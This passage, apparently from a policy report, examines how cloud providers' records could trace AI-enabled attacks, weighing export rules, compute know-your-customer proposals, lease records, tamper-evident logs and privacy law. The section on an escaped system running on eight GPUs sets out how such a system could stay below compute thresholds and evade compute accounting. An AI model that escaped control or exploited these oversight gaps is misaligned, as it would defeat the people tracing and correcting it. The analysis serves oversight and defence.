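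The start date is also in doubt. The Act set August 2, 2026, for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Investigators who want these logs for a 2026 incident should first check which date applies to the system.

### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

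In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers and resellers would have had to record each customer's name, address, email, phone number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to manage the account, and keep these records for two years after the account closed or was last used. The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

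The proposed identity checks rested on a presidential order that Donald Trump signed in January 2021, and the proposed AI reports rested on one that Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports. The Commerce Department had accepted comments on the proposed rule until April 29, 2024, but had not issued a final rule by January 2025. The proposed rule is not binding, and the export rule of November 2026 doesn't put it into force.

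Even if finalized, the proposal would have strengthened only the link from an account to a real person. It covers the IP addresses customers connect from, not the ones victims see. A provider could have complied fully and verified every foreign customer's name, yet still not known seven months later which customer had held the attacking address.

### The export rule of November 2026

For years, US export controls restricted the shipment of advanced chips to China but not the rental of the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't legally import. The department's Bureau of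 Industry and Security (BIS) has now narrowed this gap, with the stated aim of bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to companies whose parent is headquartered there. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions.

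"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold is about 760 of either chip, or 95 servers with eight chips each. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, it is about 330 chips.

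This limit is low compared with the largest training runs. The run of 10²⁶ operations that Heim and colleagues described would take 760 H100s about 19 years. The limit is still high compared with what an attacker needs. The 36-hour job in the previous section used 512 GPUs. If they were H100s, they would total about 8.1 million TPP, and the rule wouldn't apply even if the customer were a Chinese company. If they were B200s, they would total about 18.4 million, over the limit.

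A customer can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading its chips over several sites, because the limit also applies to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H200s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia. Separately they amount to about 7.9 and 6.3 million TPP, both under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is about 14.2 million and the rule applies. It is less clear how to count the chips of several unrelated Chinese customers at one site. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how the total is calculated, which they can do until January 19, 2027.

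The license requirement depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and authorities can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. This duty continues after the sale. If a data center in Brazil starts with local customers and later rents 1,000 H200s to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, its operator will need a license for that rental.

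These checks could give investigators better information about who is behind a large account, but not necessarily a record of what the account did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule describes checks on customers and their owners but no duty to log workloads. The rule does amend Part 762 of the export regulations, which covers recordkeeping, so any new duty to keep records would most likely be there. The amendment may be minor, since the same document also removes the remains of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era licensing scheme that the government never enforced. Part 762 already requires companies to keep records of export transactions for five years, but those records show who bought the chips, not who was using them at a given time.

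Some data centers may look more closely at workloads because the license requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. A data center that relies on this exemption for a large Chinese customer needs some reason to believe that the chips are recommending products and not training a language model. A written statement from the customer might be enough for the regulator, but an investigator would want power and network measurements that could contradict it.

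Other US export rules require reports, but these are not logs. The November rule also requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-owned companies that depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter has to make these reports. For sales of chips such as the H200 to China itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) requires the exporter to show that the buyer will screen remote users, and to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The government thus has a list of names before the chips leave the United States, but the list won't show which of those users was running a job at a given time.

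A 2024 scheme for data centers with advance government approval went a little further. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), these data centers had to report twice a year on the chips they had received and apparently on how they were using their computing power. Such a summary could reveal that a data center was training large models for an undeclared customer, but it would be of little use for finding a job that lasted 36 hours.

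### The Justice Department's memorandum

On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI systems did and what people instructed them to do. His memorandum creates no new legal obligations and doesn't prescribe how to keep records, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. It adds to existing guidance on judging a company's efforts to prevent wrongdoing, which prosecutors consider when deciding whether to bring charges. A company that can't reconstruct what its AI agent did could therefore be in a weaker position if the agent breaks the law.

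The memorandum tells prosecutors to ask whether independent staff could piece together an agent's actions across systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. If the agent ran on rented machines, the answer may depend on logs that the company chose not to turn on. The memorandum also mentions zero data retention, under which an AI provider doesn't store what customers send to its model or what the model replies, with some exceptions. Prosecutors should ask whether choosing this arrangement was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence.

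The pressure applies mainly to the company that uses the agent. Its cloud provider would be affected only indirectly, through customers who want longer or more detailed logs. The pressure would probably have the most effect on large firms that expect to deal with US prosecutors, and little on someone who rents 64 machines under a false name.

Poor records don't amount to a crime. If prosecutors find a company's controls inadequate, that doesn't prove criminal intent, and they may still give the company credit for a sensible program that failed to stop an offense. The Justice Department may revise the guidance. Robinson notes that it is still unclear how prosecutors will treat companies that deleted or never stored records because of privacy laws.

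## What would mandatory retention for large AI jobs record?

Under most proposals, cloud providers would record who rented large numbers of AI chips, for how long, and roughly what the chips were doing. Researchers designed these proposals mainly for huge training runs, which are already the easiest jobs to link to an account. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control could run on a few rented chips, far below the proposals' size thresholds. A much shorter record for every rented machine would be more likely to identify the account and would cost little to store.

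### The proposals

Heim and colleagues propose a law that would make cloud providers keep records of how customers use AI chips, so authorities can work out who was responsible after an incident. One reason is that a customer who is breaking the rules may not keep adequate records. Regulators could ask the provider for high-level figures on computing use, but would see the details only for enforcement or legal proceedings. Heim and colleagues compare this to the records banks and phone companies must already keep for law enforcement, but they don't specify how long cloud providers should keep theirs.

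Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, modeled their scheme on the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. It would apply to customers whose total computing use reached a threshold, which they suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider would verify the company, its directors and anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it, including their birth dates, home addresses and ID numbers. It would also ask what the computing power was for and check whether the customer's usage matched the answer. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the provider time for these checks, and a customer who reached the threshold without passing them would lose access.

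The threshold would keep the cost down, because Egan and Heim expected it to cover only a handful of AI models at first. By their account, US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. To help investigators, providers would also have to record when they granted or refused computing power above the threshold. The list of requirements doesn't include a retention period for these records.

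*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way for countries to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Each data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the registry, for example by rerunning parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trust, and then work out whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. This is a form of compute accounting, which means estimating how much computation a customer used and checking that it adds up to what the hardware could deliver.

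Suppose a data center has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can match 7 million of these to jobs in the registry, 200,000 are unexplained. Even at the H100's full rated speed, 200,000 chip-hours amount to about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their version to jobs that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors may need a job's training data or users' prompts to rerun it, so somebody has to store them. They suggest storing this data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially if the checks find no discrepancies. This could work for inspectors who check continuously, but an investigator who arrives two weeks after an attack would be too late. Their suggestion applies to sensitive data, though,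 not to records of who rented the chips.

| | Heim and colleagues | Egan and Heim | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose jobs? | Customers with enough computing power for the most advanced AI | Customers who reach about GPT-4's training total | Data centers that could take part in a large training run | Anyone using thousands of AI chips for months |
| What would the record contain? | Identity, chips rented, hours, high-level measurements | Identity, owners, purpose, high-level usage, access granted or refused | What the chips did | Models, data and code |
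| For how long? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified in the summary | Perhaps days for prompts and training data |
| Who would hold it? | The provider | The provider | The data center | The company under inspection, or the data's owners |
| Who could read it? | Regulators on request, with details only for enforcement or court cases | The government, for customers who match a high-risk profile | Inspectors | Ideally only software that reports whether the job complied |
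| What about jobs split across accounts? | Providers exchange data and estimate speed as well as totals | Providers look for fraud and share information | Inspectors account for chip-hours, perhaps even at small sites | Inspectors account for chip-hours and look for hidden data centers |

### Jobs split across accounts

A threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. Once US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting larger sums across days or accounts to avoid the reports, a practice that is now a crime.

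An AI developer could do something similar. Suppose it needs 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order on AI, and trains for 18 days at each of five providers in turn. Each provider sees only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, but it also sees that the chips are running fast enough to reach 10²⁶ in 90 days. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate a job's speed as well as its total operations.

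If the developer uses all five providers at once, each sees only a fifth of the speed. Heim and colleagues think splitting the work this way would be difficult for the most advanced models, because they expect each generation to need about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold is slightly above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each provider's share of the next generation below it, and few companies can supply that many chips.

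Scher and Thiergart are less confident because developers are getting better at training a model across several sites. They warn that developers could split a large training run among data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

Catching a developer who uses several providers at once would probably require the providers to compare customers. US antitrust law may limit what competitors can share, so Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. The technique would miss a developer who gave each provider a different company name and different payment details.

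Providers also have to keep the records properly. US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Enforcement would be harder where an AI developer runs its own data centers, because the company would be keeping records on itself. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections there.

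### A short record of every lease

Neither Heim and colleagues' list of useful data nor Egan and Heim's list of requirements includes the history of which account held which address. A provider could keep everything on both lists and still be unable to tell investigators whose machine attacked the victim.

A lease record is the smallest record that would solve this. It has one entry for each period in which an account used a particular machine or gateway at a particular address. The table shows an entry for the attacker's spot instance in the earlier example, followed by fields a fuller record could add.

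| Field | Example | Which record? | What it adds to a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Account B | Both | Whom the provider billed |
| Machine or gateway | The instance ID | Both | A way to search the audit log |
| Addresses | Public and private addresses, with port numbers if customers share an address | Both | A match with the victim's log |
| Start and end | 02:05 to 02:40 UTC on the 11th | Both | A way to rule out the address's other holders that day |
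| Chips | Type and number, if any | Fuller only | The most computation the job could have done |
| Linked machines | IDs of machines that exchanged data | Fuller only | Which machines worked together |
| Measurements | Chip activity, power and traffic every minute | Fuller only | The kind of work |

A provider should already have the information for the short record while the machine is running. In *SecLaaS*, Zawoad, Dutta and Hasan (2013) identified the user behind a public address on OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, by following links between three database tables from the public address to a private address, then to an instance and its user. A lease record would save the result with its dates, so it remains available after the provider gives the address to someone else.

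If each entry takes 200 bytes and a provider starts 10 million machines a day, the short record comes to 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 gigabytes a year. Two years of entries would fit on one 2-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues priced at $90. Backups, search tools and access controls would cost more, but still very little for a company of that size.

The fuller record is much larger because it grows with time as well as with the number of machines. If a provider writes 200 bytes a minute for each of 1,000 GPUs, it produces 288 megabytes a day and 105 gigabytes a year. At the same price per terabyte, the disk space for a year's measurements would cost less than $5. Renting those GPUs for the year would cost about $17.5 million at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume.

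For the 36-hour job on 64 machines in the earlier example, the short record would need 65 entries, one for each machine and one for the gateway. That is about 13 kilobytes, compared with about 221 megabytes for minute-by-minute measurements of all 512 GPUs.

Shared gateways could make even the short record expensive to store. If the provider wrote 200 bytes for every connection, a gateway that opened 500 connections a second would produce 8.6 gigabytes of logs a day. The provider could instead reserve a block of ports for each customer and record only who had which block. With 100 customers on the gateway and new blocks every hour, this would take 2,400 entries, or 480 kilobytes, a day. Storage cost is therefore a weak argument against either record, and privacy is a stronger one, especially against the minute-by-minute measurements.

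### How long to keep it

A one-year retention window would cover Mandiant's median espionage case (122 days) and Anthropic's case (seven months), but not the average BRICKSTORM case (393 days). Two years would cover all three and match the period that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for customers' identity records.

Existing retention rules and customs vary widely. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for the logs of high-risk systems would have been just too short in Anthropic's case. Those logs can be kept for only a twentieth as long as the documents describing the same system, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026). Hospitals, financial institutions and drug companies routinely keep audit logs for ten years or longer because of regulation, according to *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025).

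The retention period should start when a lease ends. If it started at launch, the provider could delete the entry for a machine that had been running for two years and was still attacking someone.

Thresholds are also a problem because a provider often can't tell in advance whether a customer will reach one. Suppose it normally deletes address histories after 30 days, and a customer with steady usage reaches the threshold on day 80. If the provider only then starts keeping that customer's records for longer, it has already lost the first 50 days. If it starts on day 40, at Egan and Heim's 50% warning, it still loses the first ten. A record that covers every customer from the first minute avoids this.

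### Receipts signed by the chips

A lease record identifies the account and often the machine, but not the program that ran. Baker and colleagues describe AI chips that could supply that information by signing certificates of their work, for example to confirm that a particular model produced a particular output. Each chip would sign with a secret key that its owner couldn't read. It would also need secure boot so that the owner couldn't block or delete its certificates. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Developers have already released a limited version of such certificates as open-source software.

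If the certificate included a fingerprint of the model, an investigator could compare it with the fingerprints of known models. A match would be strong evidence of what ran, but a mismatch would prove little, because even a small change to the model would change the fingerprint. Someone would also have to store the certificates outside the suspect's account.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would monitor everything going into and out of the chip, and the device would erase its signing key if anyone tried to open it. Several of these devices could jointly confirm that a training run used fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number. That may be enough for a regulator, but an investigator would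 usually want the details that this design keeps private. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that such devices could govern only the most advanced AI.

These receipts are years away. The H100 already counts the operations it performs, but Ansari notes in the hardware review that Nvidia built the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. The review cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. Its ratings cover how ready each mechanism is, not how long anyone should keep the results.

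Security is the main difficulty. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that existing AI chips may have flaws that manufacturers can't repair. If so, attackers could forge receipts until data centers replaced the chips.

A simpler version would use the trusted execution environments that some processors already have. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* describes a system in which each AI job adds one fixed-size record to an audit log. Someone could copy these records now and forge new ones once quantum computers can break the signatures. This risk matters most for records that companies keep for a decade or longer.

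### Records that nobody can quietly change

If a provider can change its own records, a court has to trust that they are accurate. Zawoad and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker, Mallory, who rents cloud machines and uses them to flood Alice's shopping website with traffic, taking it down for an hour. Alice's investigator finds the machines' addresses in her logs and sends the provider a subpoena. By then, Mallory has persuaded the provider to hand over altered logs, and the investigator can't tell that they were changed. Even if the provider were honest, Mallory could have terminated her machines and left no useful logs.

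Their solution, Secure-Logging-as-a-Service, collects logs on the computer that hosts the rented machines and stores them in a separate database. The logs therefore survive when Mallory ends her machines. To make later changes detectable, the provider does the following:

1. For each connection, it records the source address, destination address, time, port and user ID.
2. It encrypts the destination, port and user ID with a public key that belongs to the investigating agencies. The source address and time stay readable so that the provider can search for them.
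3. It computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, from the encrypted entry and the previous entry's hash. This links all the entries in a chain.
4. It adds the entry to a running fingerprint of that day's entries for the same address.
5. At the end of the day, it signs the running fingerprint and publishes the result as proof. It can also send copies to other providers.

Suppose the log has three entries and the provider later hides the second to protect Mallory. The third entry's hash depends on the second's, so when an auditor recalculates the third hash without the second entry, the result doesn't match. The provider could replace the third hash with one that fits, but the altered entry would no longer match the day's published proof. Hiding the last entry of the day leaves no gap in the chain, so the auditor should also rebuild the day's fingerprint from all the entries and compare it with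 the published one.

The scheme assumes that the provider is honest until it publishes the proof. If it was already working with Mallory on the day of the attack, it could leave out her entries before the end of the day, and these checks wouldn't reveal it. Publishing every hour would give it less time. After publication, the checks can reveal changes even if the provider, the customer and the investigator are all working together. If other providers have copies of the proof, one honest provider is enough to show the original.

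The proofs don't contain the logs. If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, the proofs show that the logs existed but can't restore them, so the scheme would also need a retention rule.

Zawoad and colleagues tested their system on a single computer running two virtual machines. Encrypting a 16-megabyte file took 1.6% longer when the traffic-monitoring software was running. The slowdown might be different in a commercial data center. One of the two methods they tried for the daily fingerprint used prime numbers of only 32 or 64 bits, which are far too small to be secure, and larger ones would be slower. Lease records would need much less processing, because the provider would write one entry per lease instead of one per connection.

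According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the closest existing equivalent among the three largest cloud providers is the signed checksums AWS offers for its audit log. AWS signs these itself, so they protect better against a customer or intruder who alters the logs than against AWS itself. None of the three providers signs or chains its records of individual requests to AI models.

### An escaped system on eight GPUs

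Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and a copy runs on one rented server with eight H100s, though some systems would need more chips and some fewer. At full rated speed, the server could perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations a year, so it would take 400 years to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's revoked order and 40 years to reach the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU AI Act.

Running the system wouldn't count toward these thresholds anyway. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that they all apply only to the computing power used to train a model. Developers can also get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari suggests that this might cut the training needed for an ability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴.

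Compute accounting could also miss the eight-GPU system. The 200,000 unexplained chip-hours at the data center were too few to hide a large training run, but they would be enough to run 34 copies of the system for the whole month.

Egan and Heim considered an AI model that spreads like a computer worm and tries to get more computing power. They wanted providers to check that anyone given access is a legitimate legal entity. But under their threshold, providers would not run these checks on a customer who rented a single server. To cover that server within a month, the threshold would have to be about 2 × 10²² operations, 5,000 times lower than 10²⁶. Any company that rented a similar server for a month would then have to submit its directors' home addresses.

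So the proposals have thresholds because of the cost of identity checks. Lease records are cheap enough not to need a threshold. This table compares lease records with a record that covers only jobs above 10²⁶ operations, assuming the provider keeps both for two years.

| Case | Record above 10²⁶ operations | Lease record for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run on 60,000 H100s | The account, its owners and the purpose they gave | The account and its machines |
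| The 36-hour job behind a gateway, traced after 100 days | Nothing | The account, but not which of the 64 machines |
| An escaped system on eight GPUs with its own address, traced after seven months | Nothing | The account and the machine |
| The exposed environment at Modal that the Hugging Face attacker used | Nothing | The account of a bystander |
| A system on hardware that its operator owns | Nothing | Nothing |

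For the training run, the threshold record is better because the provider has checked who is behind the account. For the smaller cloud jobs, the lease record at least identifies an account to investigate, even if the attacker opened it under a false name or broke into it with a stolen password. The provider can then shut down the machine and look up the addresses that the person managing it connected from.

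Training records could still help investigate an escaped system. If an attack seemed to require a very capable model, investigators could use the records to make a short list of companies that could have trained one, and each company could check whether a copy had escaped. The list would be less useful if anyone could download the model.

Neither kind of record covers a computer in someone's home or office. Ansari notes that developers can now compress abilities that used to require a data center into models that run on consumer hardware. As those models become more capable, investigators will more often trace attacks to ordinary internet connections, for which no cloud provider has records.

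## Can providers keep these records without breaching privacy?

Providers can probably keep these records without breaching privacy if the records show only which account held which address and when. The legal objections are stronger against records of whom customers communicated with, and strongest against rules that would make providers read customers' data. The closest court rulings concern phone records, emails and internet connections rather than rented machines, so applying them to cloud providers involves some guesswork.

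### Blanket retention in the EU

In 2006 the EU adopted a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of all their customers' calls, emails and connections for between six months and two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck the directive down. The court accepted that the records could help fight serious crime, but found that the directive covered everyone, including people with no link to any crime, set no proper limits on police access, and did too little to protect the records from misuse.

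Some countries kept similar laws, and in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) the Court ruled on Sweden's and Britain's. It held that EU countries can't make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime, but can order retention for particular people or places linked to serious crime. Except in emergencies, police need approval from a court or independent body before they read the records.

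Both cases concerned metadata, so keeping only metadata is a weak defense in the EU. The Court reasoned that records of someone's contacts, movements and call times can reveal their habits and relationships. It also treated storing such records as an interference with privacy, even if nobody reads them.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) made an exception that lets governments require companies to keep the IP addresses assigned to the source of all users' connections, if the purpose is to fight serious crime and the period is no longer than strictly necessary. The Court considered these addresses less sensitive than other traffic data because, on their own, they don't show whom the user contacted. It added that the address may be the only way to identify the culprit in an online crime.

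A short retention period is not enough to justify a broader law. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German rule that required companies to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four weeks.

This table applies the rulings to the records an investigator might want.

| Record | What it shows | Could an EU country make providers keep it for every customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and contact details | Who opened the account | Yes |
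| Lease record | Which account held an address, and when | Probably, for serious crime and a limited time |
| Flow logs | Whom a machine contacted | Probably only during a serious threat to national security |
| Files, prompts and model replies | The content itself | Almost certainly not |

The main rulings interpret a directive on communications services, which usually doesn't cover renting out a machine. But *La Quadrature du Net* also dealt with a French rule for hosting companies, and the Court used the EU's general data protection law to rule out blanket retention there too. A cloud provider therefore can't assume that the limits apply only to phone companies. The exception for IP addresses would presumably cover cloud providers too.

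That exception may be growing. In 2024 the Court allowed France to use retained addresses against ordinary online copyright infringement if companies kept different kinds of data strictly apart. On September 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice doesn't bind the Court, proposed applying the same reasoning to all traffic and location data. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Szpunar would allow general retention only with a "genuinely watertight separation" of the categories, so that nobody could combine them to draw precise conclusions about a person's private life.

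Szpunar nevertheless concluded that the Belgian law in the case went too far. It covered a very broad set of data without requiring real separation of the data, and in some circumstances it let companies decide what to keep and whether to extend the retention period. A law on lease records would be safer if it specified the fields and the retention period itself.

### How long is too long?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organization may keep data that identify a person only for as long as its purpose requires. The law doesn't list specific retention periods. Regulators can fine a company that keeps such data too long up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

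This gives providers a reason to delete early. A provider has to justify keeping an address history for two years, but usually doesn't have to justify deleting it after 30 days unless another law requires the record. The European Commission has acknowledged that providers often delete data to meet their data protection obligations before police ask for it, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Its Plan to Enable More Effective Law Enforcement Access*.

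The GDPR doesn't forbid providers from keeping lease records. It recognizes network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, and a law requiring retention would give providers a firmer basis. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it covers little of what a provider knows about a large corporate customer. But some customers are freelancers, and a provider with millions of accounts may find it easier to apply the GDPR's rules to every account.

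The Commission has been considering a new EU data retention law since 2025. Its two consultations ended in June and September of that year, according to the *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool* from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups critical of the idea. The review covers customer details, IP addresses and device locations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation as part of impact assessment*. TechNadu's *EU Prepares Wider Data Retention Rules, VPN Providers Could Be Affected* cites an internal document from the EU's member governments and reports that the plans could also cover cloud services.

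The Commission had planned to finish its impact assessment by March 2026 and suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June. In July, the European Parliament's research service noted that the results had still not appeared (EPRS, 2026). Even a quick proposal would need approval from the Parliament and the member governments, so a new EU retention law is unlikely to help investigators with attacks in 2026.

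### Usage records under the US Constitution

American law is less strict about records that a business already has. In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) examines a possible US rule requiring cloud providers to report on their customers' AI training. Lu concludes that the rule would probably survive a legal challenge if it were limited to usage records, but probably wouldn't if it reached encrypted content.

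The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches. Courts generally find a search when the government intrudes on something a person reasonably expects to stay private. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the phone numbers a person dials, because the phone company recorded them for its own business. Several appeals courts have since reached the same conclusion about IP addresses. Lu expects courts to extend the doctrine to records of how much computing power a customer bought and used.

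In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited this doctrine by holding that police generally need a warrant for a phone's location history, even though the phone company has it. Phones generate that history without the owner doing anything, and it can reveal almost everywhere the owner has been. This reasoning fits lease records poorly, because customers choose to rent a machine and the record gives the machine's location on the network rather than anyone's movements.

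Lu writes about reports to the government, which are more intrusive than records that stay with the provider. The Supreme Court considered retained records in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), where banks challenged a law that made them keep copies of customers' checks and other records. The Court held that keeping the records wasn't in itself a search, because the government still needed legal process to see them. This is good precedent for a lease record, although it dates from before companies could store records about everyone at almost no cost.

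The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to say. Courts are lenient about rules that require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, as long as complying isn't too burdensome. According to Lu, a customer's name, payment details and IP addresses would qualify, as would the fact that a training run took place at a certain time with a certain amount of computing power.

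A duty to assess customers' models, like the one in the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a duty to keep lease records. To comply, a provider would have to form an opinion about what a model could do, and Lu argues that courts might then apply a stricter test. A lease record avoids this problem because it contains no opinions.

### Encrypted content

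The constitutional argument changes when the provider has to look inside a customer's files. The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons, but it can bind one that searches on the government's behalf. Courts have worked out the difference mostly in cases about child sexual abuse images. US law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them but doesn't require them to look. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court therefore held that Google wasn't acting for the government when it scanned a user's files.

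Cloud providers would have a harder time making that argument about AI training. They monitor their machines for performance and security, but Lu found no public sign that they examine the models their customers train. If a new law made them start, it would be difficult for them to claim a business reason. Lu therefore sees less risk in requiring providers to report misuse they already know about.

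Courts haven't settled whether customers can reasonably expect encrypted data in cloud storage to stay private, and scholars disagree. Lu thinks they can, and compares encryption to a lock on a briefcase. The law professor Orin Kerr disagrees, arguing that encryption is more like writing a letter in a foreign language, which has never stopped the police from trying to read it. Other scholars reply that a modern encryption key can't be guessed, whereas a stranger can learn a language.

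A provider might argue that the customer consented through its terms of service. Courts are divided on this too. One held that a user had agreed to let Microsoft scan the user's online folders, while another held that an email provider's right to access messages didn't end its customers' expectation of privacy. Lu notes that the terms of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud leave customers in control of their data and don't say that the provider will monitor content for the police.

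If only the customer holds the key, the provider would have to build a way around its own encryption. Lu argues that forcing it to do so would be compelled speech, because courts have treated some computer code as speech and providers' encryption expresses their public promises about privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 against an order to help the FBI unlock a killer's iPhone, but the FBI found another way into the phone before the courts resolved the question.

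This is the weakest part of Lu's case. Some scholars regard encryption software as purely functional, like a lock, and a court that agreed might reject the speech argument. The Fourth Amendment argument would remain. The dispute matters for tracing an attack only if investigators want to know what program ran, since encryption doesn't hide the account.

### Four ways to limit the intrusion

Supporters of retention can limit what the records contain, which customers they cover, who may read them and how long providers keep them. Each limit addresses a different objection, and most make tracing harder.

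| Limit | Objection it answers | Objection it leaves | Cost to investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover only companies above a computing threshold | The law covers people with no link to the danger | Large customers' trade secrets are at risk | No record of small jobs, such as an escaped system on eight GPUs |
| Keep metadata only | Providers would have to read or decrypt content | Metadata can reveal contacts and habits | The program often stays unknown |
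| Leave records with the provider and require a warrant | Officials could browse them | Storage is itself an interference under EU law | Some delay |
| Delete records quickly and freeze them on request | Records about everyone pile up | Even a short blanket rule may be unlawful in the EU | No record when an attack comes to light late |

The second and third limits can apply to lease records without hindering investigations much. The victim's log gives police an address and a time, which should usually be enough for a warrant, and the provider then has to disclose only one entry. Current US law requires only a subpoena, so requiring a warrant would add real privacy protection.

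The other two limits conflict with what investigators need. A threshold would leave out most of the machines that attackers use. A 30-day window would have expired long before anyone discovered the attack in Mandiant's median espionage case, and a freeze can't help until then.

Lawmakers would therefore have to justify keeping every customer's records for a long period, and the hardest part would be showing that this is proportionate. A provider that starts 10 million machines a day would create 3.65 billion entries a year. Even if the police asked for 10,000 of them, that would be one in 365,000, and nearly all the rest would concern customers who had done nothing wrong. The figures on late discovery are the best available evidence that a shorter period wouldn't work. They support one year better than two, since a second year would mainly help with the rarest and slowest investigations.

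None of the four limits removes the risk of theft. In July 2024 AT&T disclosed that thieves had copied call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers from its account with an outside cloud company. The records didn't include the content of messages, but they showed which numbers had been in contact. The thieves took them in April 2024, and most dated from May to October 2022. If AT&T had deleted that copy after a year, the thieves wouldn't have found those 2022 records.

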